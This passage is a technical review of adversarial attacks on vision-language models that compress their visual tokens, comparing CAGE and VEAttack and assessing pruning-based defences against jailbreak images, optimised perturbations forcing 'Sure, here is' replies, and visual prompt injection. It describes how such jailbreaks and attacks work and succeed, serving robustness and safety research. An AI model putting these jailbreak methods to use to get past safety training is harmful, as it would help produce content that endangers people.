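The advantage is largest on TextVQA. Zhang, Liu and colleagues attribute this to the answer often depending on a few tokens that contain the text, whose loss the rest of the picture can't make up for. They say the gap is narrower at 32 and 16 tokens because there is limited room for further damage. On VQA-v2, CAGE pushes the model slightly below the 44.3% it scores with no image, so on balance the attacked image misleads it.

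CAGE's advantage also shrinks as the perturbation bound grows, so the choice of which tokens to attack matters most when the bound is small. On VQA-v2 with VisionZip at 64 tokens, the advantage falls from 10.5 points at 2/255 to 4.9 at 4/255 and 1.0 at 8/255. At 192 tokens and 8/255, VEAttack is ahead by 0.1 points.

### How much of the advantage comes from compression

CAGE is already well ahead of VEAttack on the full model, which discards no tokens. On VQA-v2, its lead is 6.4 points on the full model and 9.0 points at 64 tokens. Only the 2.6-point increase needs an explanation that involves compression. The lead grows by 4.0 points on TextVQA and 2.4 on GQA.

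Comparing the attacks in accuracy points may understate the role of compression, because a compressed model starts closer to its no-image accuracy. The share of the remaining gap that CAGE removes accounts for this difference. On VQA-v2, VEAttack leaves the full model 11.5 points above the no-image score, and CAGE removes 56% of that gap. At 64 tokens, it removes 93% of the corresponding gap. By this measure too, more than half of the effect is present without compression on VQA-v2 and TextVQA, and about half on GQA.

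CAGE uses attention scores to predict which tokens will survive, so its predictions should be poor for DivPrune, which chooses tokens for diversity. If CAGE's additional gain under compression comes from hitting the surviving tokens, it should appear with the other four compressors, which all use attention in some form, but not with DivPrune. The results at 64 tokens show this pattern. The figures are again the points by which CAGE beats VEAttack.

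| Questions | Full model | DivPrune, 64 tokens | Mean of the other four, 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 2.9 | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| TextVQA | 8.2 | 8.3 | 13.2 |
| VQA-v2 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 9.8 |

CAGE's advantage with DivPrune is about the same as on the full model. With the other compressors it is 3 to 5 points larger, which is a fair estimate of how much targeting the tokens that survive pruning adds at this budget. This pattern does not hold in every setting. At 16 tokens, CAGE's advantage on GQA is larger with DivPrune than with the other compressors, and on VQA-v2 it is nearly equal.

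Changing the range of budgets that CAGE averages over gives similar evidence. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues raised the upper end from 192 to 384, which moves weight towards lower-ranked tokens, robust accuracy on the full model barely changed, from 49.4% to 49.0%. On the model that keeps 64 tokens, it rose from 43.0% to 45.6%, so the attack became weaker where the mismatch account predicts it would. Of the four ranges they tried, the narrowest, 16 to 64, gave the strongest attack on the model that keeps 32 tokens, at 42.0%, and the weakest on the full model, at 54.2%. But from narrowest to widest, the four ranges gave 42.0%, 45.4%, 43.1% and 45.8% at 32 tokens. This irregular pattern suggests that differences of two points can arise by chance.

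A simpler explanation for most of CAGE's advantage is that it attacks tokens the full model also relies on. A compressor can discard most tokens with little loss of accuracy only if the full model was making little use of them. With VisionZip, LLaVA retains 94% of its benchmark average using a ninth of its tokens, so an attack on the tokens that VisionZip ranks highest also hits most of what the full model relies on. CAGE's first loss, without the alignment term, lowers the full model's accuracy on VQA-v2 by 5.0 points more than VEAttack does, which is about as much as the attack on 192 tokens gained against the compressed models. The better a pruning rule is at finding the tokens that matter, the less difference it should make whether an attack is designed for the full model or the pruned one.

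An attack that selects tokens badly is weaker than one that doesn't select them at all. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues had CAGE rank tokens by vector size instead of attention, robust accuracy rose to 65.2% on the full model and 60.6% at 64 tokens, compared with 55.8% and 53.5% under VEAttack. Focusing on high-attention tokens is also an established idea in adversarial attacks generally. PA-Attack, an encoder attack from February 2026, uses attention scores to focus the perturbation on critical tokens and updates them as the attack shifts the encoder's attention. Its abstract, as reposted on OpenTrain, reports an average score reduction of 75.1% across tasks and models and does not mention compression.

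The results on Qwen2.5-VL are weaker and harder to interpret. Zhang, Liu and colleagues resized every image so that the model produced 144 tokens, then tested three compressors at budgets of 72 and 36 tokens. At these budgets, CAGE's average advantage was 0.5 and 1.2 points respectively on GQA, 3.0 and 4.3 on TextVQA, and 4.6 and 1.2 on VQA-v2. On the full model, the advantage was almost zero on GQA and VQA-v2 but 4.1 points on TextVQA. The researchers suggest that the mismatch is smaller because Qwen's encoder already merges neighbouring patches, so VEAttack works on merged tokens.

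That can't be the whole explanation. Qwen merges patches whether or not a compressor follows, and a compressor that keeps 36 of the 144 merged tokens still discards three-quarters of what VEAttack distorted. On LLaVA, keeping 192 of 576 tokens discards only two-thirds, yet CAGE's advantage there is several times larger on GQA and VQA-v2. Attention scores may identify the important tokens less accurately in Qwen's encoder, but the experiments don't test this.

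### Stronger attacks and failures that only pruning causes

The mismatch account predicts that an attack aimed at the tokens that survive pruning should do more damage after pruning. More damage would not necessarily mean that the attack also reveals more failures that only pruning causes. Two papers from September 2026, which share five authors, tested whether it does by rerunning CAGE.

Li and colleagues ran CAGE and VEAttack at 4/255 with four compressors, four budgets and three question sets: POPE, TextVQA and MME, a set of yes-or-no questions about perception and reasoning. Among images that both versions of LLaVA had answered correctly before the attack, 5.92% became compression-specific failures under CAGE and 5.49% under VEAttack. CAGE also made the full model fail on 50.20% of the images that model had answered correctly before, compared with 45.95% for VEAttack. On TextVQA, where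 CAGE is strongest, it produced fewer compression-specific failures than VEAttack with each compressor. It broke the full model on 71% of those images, compared with 61% for VEAttack, so fewer images remained on which a compression-specific failure could occur.

Yan and colleagues used the tighter bound of 2/255 and only questions that LLaVA answered correctly with the image and wrongly with a black one. CAGE cut the full model's accuracy from 93.2% to 34.4%. Of the cases that the full model had answered correctly before the attack, 64.5% failed without any compression. Among the cases that it still answered correctly under attack, and that the pruned model had answered correctly on the clean image, 43.1% failed once the model pruned its tokens. CAGE can therefore cause many pruning-only failures among the cases that the full model still gets right, but it leaves few such cases.

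Zhang, Liu and colleagues designed CAGE to lower accuracy, not to preserve the full model's answers, so neither result contradicts them. But the results limit what "compression-aligned" can mean. CAGE takes account of the tokens a compressor is likely to keep, and those are largely the same tokens the full model needs.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues have since weakened their main claim. In the abstract of their January preprint, they wrote that existing encoder attacks "can substantially overestimate the robustness" of compressed models. In the abstract of the version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, they wrote that these attacks "cannot fully disclose" the models' vulnerabilities, though they still ended by warning that assessments which ignore compression can be "overly optimistic". The weaker wording fits the data better. VEAttack overestimates the robustness of a compressed LLaVA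 by 9.0 points on VQA-v2 at 64 tokens, but by the same standard it also overestimates the robustness of the full model, which it was designed to attack, by 6.4 points.

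## The view that pruning protects the model

When a compressor discards tokens that an attack has distorted, Zhang, Liu and colleagues see a flaw in the attack that better targeting can correct. Gu and colleagues regard the pruning as a defence, arguing that some visual tokens make a model easier to mislead even when nobody has perturbed the image, and that removing them makes the model more robust.

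Language models learn to refuse harmful requests mostly from text. A vision-language model also receives visual tokens, which never match the vectors of words perfectly. Gu and colleagues suggest that the worst-matched tokens act as out-of-distribution inputs, unlike those in the training data, and make the model's behaviour unpredictable. By their argument, removing these tokens should bring the model closer to the conditions in which its safety training works.

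### Which tokens the defence removes

Their method, OOD-VTP, prunes inside the language model. At a chosen layer, it computes a distance for each visual token j:

Dⱼ = minᵢ(−aᵢⱼ) = −maxᵢ aᵢⱼ,

where i runs over the second half of the text tokens and aᵢⱼ is the average attention that text token i pays to visual token j. The method drops a fixed share of the visual tokens, starting with the largest distances. A token therefore survives if at least one of the later text tokens attends to it strongly.

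The method ranks tokens by attention, much as FastV does, and Gu and colleagues call this ranking a proxy for misalignment, not proof of it. As a separate check, they compared each visual token with the mean vector of the later text tokens. At layers 13, 15 and 17 of Qwen2.5-VL, the tokens the method drops were less similar to that mean than the tokens it keeps.

### Results on jailbreak images

Their main tests use jailbreak images without a perturbation bound. In SafeBench, each image shows a harmful instruction as text on a white background, and the question asks the model to fill in the steps. HADES and MM-SafetyBench combine such text with generated pictures. The table gives the percentage of requests that Qwen2.5-VL refused.

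| Compressor | SafeBench | HADES | MM-SafetyBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 8.5 | 33.7 | 20.4 |
| FastV | 0.0 | 29.8 | 38.2 | 22.7 |
| PyramidDrop | 4.5 | 20.2 | 38.6 | 21.1 |
| OOD-VTP | 31.5 | 30.0 | 39.5 | 33.7 |

These figures come from a search for phrases such as "I am sorry". Gu and colleagues also had GPT-5 mini grade the answers, and gave no credit when the model had misunderstood the image. By that stricter measure, OOD-VTP raised the average from 40.0% to 50.1%, while FastV and PyramidDrop lowered it slightly. On LLaVA-OneVision, the other model they tested, OOD-VTP raised the average refusal rate from 15.5% to 24.4%. Averaging groups of visual tokens achieved about two-thirds of that gain.

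The choice of layer seems to matter more than the choice of ranking. When Gu and colleagues moved FastV to the layers between 13 and 17, its refusal rate on SafeBench rose from zero to 29.5%, compared with 32.5% for OOD-VTP in the same experiment. They explain that text tokens gradually absorb the useful visual information, so the misfit tokens stand out in the middle layers. But the best layer was 2 for Qwen2.5-VL on HADES, and 3, 4 and 5 for LLaVA-OneVision on the three safety sets, which is early for the text tokens to have absorbed much.

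They chose the layer and the share of tokens to prune separately for each benchmark, using 30% of that benchmark's data. When they used layer 14 for both SafeBench and MM-SafetyBench, the gain on SafeBench was almost as large, but the gain on MM-SafetyBench fell from 5.9 to 1.9 points.

Pruning lowers ordinary performance mainly on reading tasks. With 75% of the tokens pruned, Qwen2.5-VL's score on OCRBench, a set of 1,000 questions about text in images, fell from 861 to 753. Its score on MMStar, a general benchmark, fell from 55.8 to 52.2, while its score on MME rose slightly. With only 25% pruned, the OCRBench score was 855, and the model still showed about half of the gain on SafeBench.

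SafeBench images consist of text, so some of the protection may come from the model reading them less well. In the examples Gu and colleagues show, heavier pruning removes many of the tokens that cover the harmful words. The stricter grading excludes cases where the model misunderstood the instruction entirely, but a model that reads only part of an instruction may still recognise enough to refuse.

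### Pruning that makes a model less safe

In *Understanding and Mitigating Token-Pruning-Induced Vulnerabilities in VLMs*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found that most pruning makes the model more vulnerable. They ran LLaVA-1.5 on three sets of jailbreak images and measured how often it complied. The table shows some of their results, with utility averaged over four ordinary benchmarks.

| Compression | Tokens removed | Jailbreak success | Utility |
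|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 54.0% | 64.5 |
| Random pruning | 75% | 52.7% | 63.0 |
| PruMerge | 75% | 61.9% | 61.1 |
| SparseVLM | 75% | 62.7% | 61.8 |
| FasterVLM (ranks by CLS attention) | 75% | 63.2% | 64.3 |
| LLaVA-MQT | 99.3% | 46.8% | 57.5 |
| LLaVA-Mini | 99.8% | 32.0% | 64.6 |

All six tested pruning rules that rank tokens by importance made the model less safe, and jailbreak success rose as the share of tokens pruned increased from zero to 80%. Random pruning made almost no difference, so the harm comes from which tokens are removed rather than how many.

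Wang and colleagues attribute the harm to attention. Let S be the total attention weight, before normalisation, on the visual tokens that carry the harmful content, and N the total on all other visual tokens. The harmful share is then

ρ = S / (S + N).

If S is 0.2 and N is 0.8, the harmful share is 20%. A pruning rule that keeps every harmful token but removes three-quarters of N raises the share to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.2), or 50%. Random pruning shrinks S and N by about the same factor and leaves the share near 20%. Zhang, Liu and colleagues had suggested that this renormalisation might weaken an attack that relied on background tokens, but here it strengthens an attack that relies on foreground tokens.

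Two interventions support this explanation. Deleting image backgrounds raised jailbreak success on MM-SafetyBench from 59.4% to 65.9%, while deleting the foreground lowered it to 50.0%. Spreading attention more evenly over the tokens kept by TRIM, a text-guided pruning rule, lowered success from about 65% to 58%. But the concentration of attention does not explain the differences between pruning rules. FasterVLM had the highest jailbreak success of the six, although its attention was the second most evenly spread.

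LLaVA-MQT and LLaVA-Mini use learned query vectors, rather than token selection, to gather information from the whole image into a few tokens, or just one in LLaVA-Mini. Wang and colleagues think this makes the models safer because it blends harmful content with harmless content. But comparing them with LLaVA-1.5 doesn't isolate the effect of compression, because these models also learned their queries in training. They may also be safer because they receive less of the harmful content. Randomly pruning 99% of the tokens lowered jailbreak success on MM-SafetyBench from 59.4% to 34.9%. LLaVA-Mini's high utility score is only partial evidence against this explanation, because one of the four utility benchmarks, ScienceQA, barely depends on the image. Deleting the foreground lowered accuracy there only from 69.6% to 65.3%.

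Wang and colleagues also designed a remedy, safety-aware pruning, which keeps the token budget unchanged. It works in three steps:

1. Find the ten kept tokens that combine high attention from the text with low similarity to a safety instruction.
2. Replace the lowest-scoring kept tokens, a tenth of the total, with randomly chosen discarded ones.
3. Move 60% of the attention on the ten suspect tokens to the restored ones.

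With this addition, jailbreak success under five pruning rules fell from 59.8–63.2% to 44.8–50.2%, below the rate for the unpruned model. Most of the improvement came from moving attention. For TRIM on MM-SafetyBench, restoring tokens alone lowered jailbreak success from 65.9% to 63.9%, while moving attention alone lowered it to 53.6%. Restoring tokens mainly helped ordinary accuracy, which moving attention alone had reduced.

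The results of Gu and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues conflict less than their titles suggest. In both studies, ordinary pruning rules gave no reliable protection, and FastV eliminated refusals on SafeBench. Li and colleagues cite the two together as evidence that compression can change robustness in either direction, depending on how it selects visual evidence. The depth at which pruning happens may also matter. OOD-VTP and the text-guided rules all discard the tokens that the text attends to least, but OOD-VTP often does so in the middle of the language model, after the text tokens have taken in information from the whole image.

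*SafePTR* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier defence, prunes tokens for safety alone. It removes the 10% of image tokens and the 10% of text tokens that differ most from a safety instruction. In LLaVA-1.5, it does this only at layers 7 and 8, then restores the tokens. Jailbreak success fell from 51.0% to 1.6% on FigStep, the set of typographic images on which SafeBench is based, and from 52.3% to 1.2% on MM-SafetyBench. The score on MM-Vet, a general benchmark, rose from 30.3 to 32.3, but fell to 24.5 when the tokens were not restored.

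Chen, Lyu and colleagues attribute unsafe behaviour to fewer than 1% of the tokens. Their experiments fit that claim poorly. Jailbreak success on FigStep was still 39.4% after they removed 2.5% of the tokens, and it fell to 4.2% only when they removed 5%. Either the harmful content is spread across more tokens than they estimate, or their ranking often misses it.

### Refusing a request and resisting a perturbation

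Refusing harmful requests is a different property from resisting small perturbations. A typographic jailbreak works when the model reads the image correctly and then follows a request it should refuse. VEAttack and CAGE make the model misread an image that looks unchanged to a person. Removing image information can make a model safer against typographic jailbreaks, as random pruning of 99% of the tokens shows, but it usually makes the model's answers to ordinary questions worse.

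Gu and colleagues measured both properties under CAGE, with Qwen2.5-VL as the target. On SafeBench, the attacked model refused 16.4% of requests without pruning and 29.8% with OOD-VTP. On GQA, the attack lowered accuracy by about 21 points in both cases, from 60.3% to 39.2% without pruning and from 60.5% to 39.7% with OOD-VTP. OOD-VTP therefore raised the refusal rate by about 13 points but gave almost no protection against wrong answers.

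### Optimised perturbations that lose their effect

The best evidence that pruning filters out adversarial content comes from perturbations designed to produce a particular response. Gu and colleagues ran PGD on Qwen2.5-VL for up to 1,500 steps, stopping early if the model began its answer to a harmful request with "Sure, here is". They then compared attack success on the unpruned model with attack success on the pruned model when the attack did not account for the pruning rule.

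| Perturbation bound | Without pruning | With OOD-VTP |
|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 58% | 4% |
| 32/255 | 62% | 8% |
| 64/255 | 66% | 10% |
| None | 66% | 14% |

These reductions are large, even though the bounds are at least eight times as loose as the 2/255 used in most of the CAGE experiments. The stopping rule may exaggerate the reductions, because an attack that stops as soon as it succeeds leaves little margin, and almost any later change to the computation might undo it. Gu and colleagues did not report a control using random pruning or another compressor in this test.

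The tests of FORCE, an attack designed to transfer between models, did include FastV. Without pruning, FORCE succeeded on 11.0% of the requests in one set and 2.7% in another. It succeeded on none in either set with FastV or OOD-VTP. These equal results suggest that removing misaligned tokens was not essential to stopping the attack, although FORCE succeeded so rarely without pruning that the test could hardly distinguish the two methods.

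Another test used images that other researchers had made by running PGD on the older Qwen2-VL. OOD-VTP raised refusals from 92.3% to 97.1% at 16/255 and from 90.4% to 99.0% at 64/255. The percentages are consistent with a set of 104 images, which would make the gains five and nine images.

No attack described so far included OOD-VTP's pruning step in its optimisation. The typographic images were not optimised against the model, and CAGE is designed for compression in general but not for this pruning rule. The results therefore show how OOD-VTP performs against attackers who do not plan for it, the only kind Wang and colleagues consider.

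Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Localize and Neutralize*, give a reason why removing tokens can stop such attacks. They studied visual prompt injection, in which a perturbed image makes the model produce a response the attacker chose. They replaced short runs of consecutive image tokens with zeros, one run at a time, and checked whether the attack still worked. It usually did, but its success rate fell sharply when the run fell in one of a few narrow stretches, so the attack depended on a small part of the image representation.

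Their defence, Gradient Token Masking, looks for those tokens directly. It takes h₁, the vector from which the model predicts the first word of its answer, and scores each image token eⱼ by how strongly it affects the length of that vector:

sⱼ = ‖ ∇ₑⱼ ‖h₁‖ ‖.

It then sets the highest-scoring 5% of tokens to zero, which would be about 29 of LLaVA's 576. Against one family of attacks, this lowered the average success rate from 99.6% to 1.3% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 90.5% to zero on Qwen2-VL. The defence is weaker when the attacker's response starts with the word the model would have used anyway. In a test of such cases, 24.6% of attacks still succeeded.

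An attack counts as successful here when the model produces the attacker's response, so a low success rate does not show that the model answered correctly. Performance on clean images also drops noticeably. Zhang, Ma and colleagues report virtually no loss in their main results, but they report in an appendix that Qwen2-VL's MM-Vet score fell from 62.3 to 56.8. Its accuracy on questions about tiny objects in high-resolution images fell from 67.6% to 61.8%.

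Gradient Token Masking removes the most influential tokens, whereas a compressor built for speed is designed to keep them. If a compressor's ranking were unrelated to the attack, discarding three-quarters of the tokens would on average remove three-quarters of those the attack depends on, and a targeted attack would probably fail. But if those tokens also rank highly, the compressor will keep them and discard the harmless ones around them. Chen, Lyu and colleagues suggest that the harmful tokens they found may be attention sinks, which receive far more attention than their content warrants. A compressor that ranks by attention would tend to keep such tokens.

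### What should happen if pruning protects

If pruning protects the model, attacks built on the full model should do less harm after compression on jailbreaks, on ordinary questions and at small perturbation bounds. The comparison must account for the accuracy that the model loses on clean images when compressed. But an attack poorly matched to the compressed model would also do less harm, so this result alone could not distinguish protection from the mismatch that Zhang, Liu and colleagues describe.

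An attack that includes the pruning rule in its optimisation can help show whether pruning itself protects the model or the original attack was weaker because it was built on the full model. If pruning protects the model, most of the benefit should survive such an attack, but several older pruning-based defences failed this test. Gu and colleagues ran one on OOD-VTP, and it regained some but not all of the lost success.

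## How much strength full-model attacks lose after compression

When any wrong answer counts as a success, full-model attacks keep most of their strength after a vision-language model prunes its tokens. The jailbreak perturbations that Gu and colleagues tested mostly failed after pruning, but each had to make the model begin its reply with particular words. An attack on question answering is easier because it only has to make the answer wrong.

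### The same attacked images with and without pruning

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues made the most direct comparison. With white-box access to the full model, they computed a perturbation of up to 32/255 over the whole image. They minimised a loss on only the first token of the answer, making a list of correct answers less likely and a list of wrong answers more likely. They then tested the attacked images on the full model and on a version in which FastV kept 20% of the visual tokens at layer 2. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

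| Model and questions | Clean: full / pruned | Attacked: full / pruned |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, POPE | 97.8 / 88.4 | 12.1 / 12.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, POPE | 90.0 / 82.0 | 28.7 / 22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, POPE | 95.5 / 82.0 | 14.7 / 16.6 |
| LLaVA, TextVQA | 88.2 / 74.3 | 13.1 / 19.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, TextVQA | 63.2 / 58.2 | 15.4 / 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, TextVQA | 91.4 / 66.6 | 32.6 / 30.8 |
| LLaVA, MME | 87.1 / 83.6 | 47.1 / 46.5 |
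| LLaVA-NeXT, MME | 86.2 / 82.6 | 44.6 / 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, MME | 90.9 / 74.5 | 20.5 / 32.7 |

Accuracy under attack averages 25.4% for the full models and 26.7% for the pruned ones across the nine rows. Pruning raises accuracy in four rows and lowers it in five. The attack weakens most on Qwen2.5-VL with MME, where accuracy rises from 20.5% to 32.7% after pruning. It becomes stronger on LLaVA-NeXT with POPE, where accuracy falls from 28.7% to 22.9%.

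However, the pruned models had less accuracy to lose. Their clean accuracy averages 76.9%, compared with 87.8% for the full models, so they lose 50.2 points under attack instead of 62.4. The pruned model keeps a larger share of its clean accuracy than the full model in eight of the nine rows, and the average share rises from 29% to 35%. By this measure, the attack is usually a little weaker after pruning.

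The other two compressors give similar results. With SparseVLM, attacked accuracy rises in five of nine pairs, and the share of clean accuracy kept under attack rises in eight. With PyramidDrop, the counts are five and seven. The two sets of results may not be fully independent, because both compressors have exactly the same pruned accuracies for Qwen2.5-VL on POPE (77.81% clean and 30.57% attacked), which suggests a copying error in one of the tables.

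Zhang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that compression often weakens ordinary attacks, but the summary scores they print exaggerate the effect. Each score is the share of clean accuracy that the full model keeps under attack minus the share that the pruned model keeps. The printed scores for FastV average −0.22, but recalculating them from the printed accuracies gives −0.06.

Two features of the experiment favour the attack. The perturbation bound is sixteen times the 2/255 used in most of the encoder attacks, which gives the attack a wide margin to survive a change to the model. The experiment also uses only questions that the model answers differently without the image. If the model answers a yes-or-no question correctly with the image, it must answer wrongly when the image is removed, so LLaVA would score only about 2% on these POPE questions with no image. An attack that only destroyed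 the visual evidence would therefore push accuracy far below the 50% of random guessing. Pruned LLaVA's 12.7% accuracy means that little usable evidence reached the answer, but it doesn't show that the attack's chosen wrong answer survived the pruning.

Tests with random noise don't suggest that FastV filters out perturbations in general. Noise within the same bound lowered LLaVA's accuracy on POPE by 2.3 points without pruning and by 9.3 points with it. In six of the nine pairs, noise reduced the pruned model's performance more than the full model's.

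### VEAttack at smaller token budgets

The experiments on CAGE by Zhang, Liu and colleagues also show how VEAttack fares against LLaVA at the tighter bound of 2/255. On VQA-v2, robust accuracy under VEAttack fell from 55.8% with all 576 tokens to 50.3% with 16, averaged over the five compressors. Clean accuracy fell further, from 74.5% to 61.6%. To separate the effect of the attack from the information lost through compression, they define conditional robust accuracy:

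CRA = R / C,

where R is robust accuracy and C is clean accuracy. Between 576 and 16 tokens, it rises from 0.75 to 0.82 on VQA-v2, from 0.60 to 0.64 on TextVQA and from 0.70 to 0.84 on GQA. Taken at face value, compression makes the model more robust. Zhang, Liu and colleagues call that reading misleading, because the ratio does not rise steadily under CAGE.

The ratio also rises for an arithmetical reason. LLaVA answers 44.3% of VQA-v2 questions correctly without the image, and damage to the image need not affect those answers. If an attack destroyed all the visual information at every token budget, robust accuracy would stay at 44.3%, but the ratio would still rise from 44.3/74.5 = 0.59 with all tokens to 44.3/61.6 = 0.72 with 16. This increase is larger than the one under VEAttack.

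Subtracting the no-image accuracy B from both terms removes this effect:

corrected CRA = (R − B) / (C − B).

The corrected ratio is the share of the image's contribution to accuracy that remains after the attack. For VQA-v2, it is (55.8 − 44.3)/(74.5 − 44.3) = 11.5/30.2 = 0.38 with all tokens, and (50.3 − 44.3)/(61.6 − 44.3) = 6.0/17.3 = 0.35 with 16. Zhang, Liu and colleagues do not report this ratio. It is calculated here from their average accuracies, with B equal to 44.3% on VQA-v2, 10.3% on TextVQA and 21.7% on GQA. Each cell gives the plain ratio first and the corrected one second.

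| Tokens kept | VQA-v2 | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 576 (full model) | 0.75 / 0.38 | 0.60 / 0.52 | 0.70 / 0.53 |
| 192 | 0.75 / 0.38 | 0.59 / 0.50 | 0.73 / 0.56 |
| 128 | 0.76 / 0.39 | 0.59 / 0.50 | 0.74 / 0.57 |
| 64 | 0.77 / 0.38 | 0.58 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.60 |
| 32 | 0.78 / 0.35 | 0.61 / 0.50 | 0.79 / 0.62 |
| 16 | 0.82 / 0.35 | 0.64 / 0.51 | 0.84 / 0.69 |

The rise disappears on VQA-v2 and TextVQA, where VEAttack removes about the same share of what the image contributes whether the model keeps all its tokens or a small fraction of them. On GQA, the corrected ratio still rises at every step, from 0.53 to 0.69, so VEAttack loses strength there.

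The steady increase on GQA is less certain than it looks. With a thousand questions, the standard error of a corrected ratio is up to about 0.05 for the full model and 0.08 at 16 tokens, so the difference of 0.16 is slightly under two standard errors. All five compressors show an increase at 16 tokens, with corrected ratios from 0.60 for VisionZip to 0.85 for FlowCut, but they were tested on the same questions, so their results are not independent. If the increase is real, it probably reflects how VEAttack chooses its targets, since the corrected ratio under CAGE is 0.46 both with all tokens and with 16.

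The GQA increase is also not clear on Qwen2.5-VL, where the corrected ratio is 0.27 with all 144 tokens and 0.30 with 36. On TextVQA the ratio falls from 0.49 to 0.35, so the same perturbations do relatively more harm after compression. VisionZip lowers it the most, to 0.25, and DivPrune the least, to 0.43.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues suggest why pruning might strengthen an attack that wasn't designed for it. On 100 images attacked with VEAttack, they ranked LLaVA's tokens by attention and measured how far each had moved from its clean value. Average distortion was greatest among the few highest-ranked tokens and fell as lower-ranked ones were included. A compressor that ranks by attention therefore keeps the most distorted tokens and discards the cleaner ones. This works against the dilution they describe elsewhere, and the two effects could roughly cancel. DivPrune doesn't rank by attention,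 so its smaller fall on Qwen2.5-VL fits this explanation, but LLaVA shows no comparable difference between compressors on TextVQA.

Under a looser perturbation bound, the attack removes most of the image's contribution to accuracy, which leaves little for compression to protect. With VisionZip on VQA-v2, VEAttack at 4/255 removes more than 90% of that contribution from both the full model and the 16-token model. The full model's accuracy falls to within 2.8 points of its no-image accuracy, and the 16-token model's to within 0.4. The plain ratio still rises from 0.63 for the full model to 0.71 for the 16-token model.

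### Compression that is the same for every input

Several years earlier, researchers studied how attacks transfer to networks compressed in two other ways, weight pruning and quantisation. Weight pruning sets the least important weights to zero or removes whole filters, which are groups of weights that respond to one pattern. Engineers usually retrain the network briefly afterwards. Quantisation rounds the weights, and often the intermediate values too, to low-precision numbers such as 8-bit integers. Both methods change the model once, before deployment, so the change is the same for every input.

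In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models*, Vora, Patwari and colleagues (2023) trained four image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They ran seven attacks on each full classifier and tested the resulting images on copies with between 10% and 50% of their filters removed. Under PGD, the full ResNet50 classified 7.8% of the images correctly, and the copies pruned by one common rule classified between 7.1% and 8.3% correctly. Random guessing gives 10%, so PGD had almost no room to do more damage to the pruned copies.

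The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for very small perturbations, was much weaker in this experiment and so makes a more informative test. Under this attack, the full ResNet50 kept 87% of its clean accuracy and the same pruned copies kept between 86% and 89%. There were some exceptions with a different pruning rule. When it removed 10% of the filters, accuracy under PGD rose from 7.4% to 18.3% on MobileNet and from 7.1% to 18.4% on DenseNet121, but at 20% pruning both figures fell below 7%. Because these gains disappeared with more pruning, they look more like an accident of retraining than an effect of the missing filters.

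An earlier study found a clearer case of weak transfer. Matachana, Co and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness and Transferability of Universal Attacks on Compressed Models*, used universal perturbations, each a single pattern that an attacker adds to every image. Their model was ResNet18, and their images came from CIFAR-10 and from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They compared two kinds of weight pruning:

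- Post-training pruning removed the 30% least active units in one block of a finished network, followed by retraining. Perturbations passed between this network and the full one with little loss.
- Soft filter pruning removed 10% of the filters in each layer while the network was still learning. Perturbations from this network were only about half as harmful to the full model, and it also resisted perturbations from the other models better.

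Matachana and colleagues attribute the difference to the features each network learns. Pruning a finished network keeps most of its features, whereas pruning during training leads to different ones. On CIFAR-10, soft filter pruning also cut clean accuracy from 94.0% to 79.5%, so the two networks compared were very unequal. On SVHN, accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 96.8%, but attacks still transferred less well to the pruned network.

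An attack computed on the full model can be stronger against their quantised networks than one computed on the quantised networks themselves. On CIFAR-10, perturbations computed on the networks with 2 to 4 bits made those networks misclassify 54–63% of images, while perturbations from the full model or the post-training pruned ones achieved 67% or more. Rounding, like top-k selection, is a step function with a derivative of zero almost everywhere. The quantised networks had seemed more robust because of gradient masking, and the full model supplied a better gradient. There was no such difference on SVHN.

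### Similar gradients and separate training

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied the opposite direction. They asked whether an attacker who has the small model on a phone can use it to fool the large model on a server. Their measure compares a transferred attack with one computed directly on the target:

relative fooling rate = (A_clean − A_transfer) / (A_clean − A_direct),

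where each A is the target's accuracy on the corresponding images. A value of 1 means that transfer costs the attack nothing.

With PGD at 8/255, perturbations from a quantised or pruned ResNet50 scored 1.00 against the full one on CIFAR-10, while those from a separately trained ResNet50 scored 0.66. The architecture was the same in both cases, so the shared weights made much of the difference. This may explain the weak transfer from soft filter pruning, which removes filters during training. On the much larger ImageNet, quantisation again scored 1.00, but weight pruning scored only 0.77, barely above the 0.74 of a separately trained network.

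Hong and colleagues found that the similarity of the two models' input gradients predicted transfer better than the similarity of their outputs or internal features. When they retrained the small models to be less like the large ones, attacks from the retrained models transferred 50–80% less. Ordinary retraining had a smaller effect. After 200 more rounds on the same data, the relative fooling rate of a one-step attack fell from 0.82 to 0.54, while the rate for PGD stayed near 1.

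*AERIAL* (Rehman and Shafique, September 2026) supports the link with gradients and tests transfer from the full model to the compressed one. The experiments used two small networks, EEGNet and ShallowConvNet, that read brain signals and classify which of four movements a person is imagining. Removing half of the weights, or rounding weights and intermediate values to 8 bits, barely changed clean accuracy. The paper's transfer efficiency is the same ratio as the relative fooling rate, and its gradient similarity is the cosine between the full and compressed models' input gradients.

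| Network and compression | Transfer efficiency, full to compressed | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|
| EEGNet, half the weights removed | 0.963 | 0.921 |
| EEGNet, 8-bit | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| ShallowConvNet, half the weights removed | 0.897 | 0.901 |
| ShallowConvNet, 8-bit | 0.979 | 0.996 |

Full-model attacks kept about 96% and 90% of their effect after weight pruning, and 99% and 98% after quantisation. The difference between full and half-pruned models appeared in all nine people whose signals Rehman and Shafique tested. But within one kind of compression, people with more similar gradients did not consistently show better transfer, and Rehman and Shafique present the gradient explanation as a correlation. Attacks computed directly on the compressed models were as strong as those computed on the full models, so the small loss in transfer did not mean that compression had made the models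 more robust. EEGNet's accuracy under direct PGD was 22.8% before compression and between 22.5% and 23.6% after it, except in a version with 70% of its weights removed, which could barely classify clean signals.

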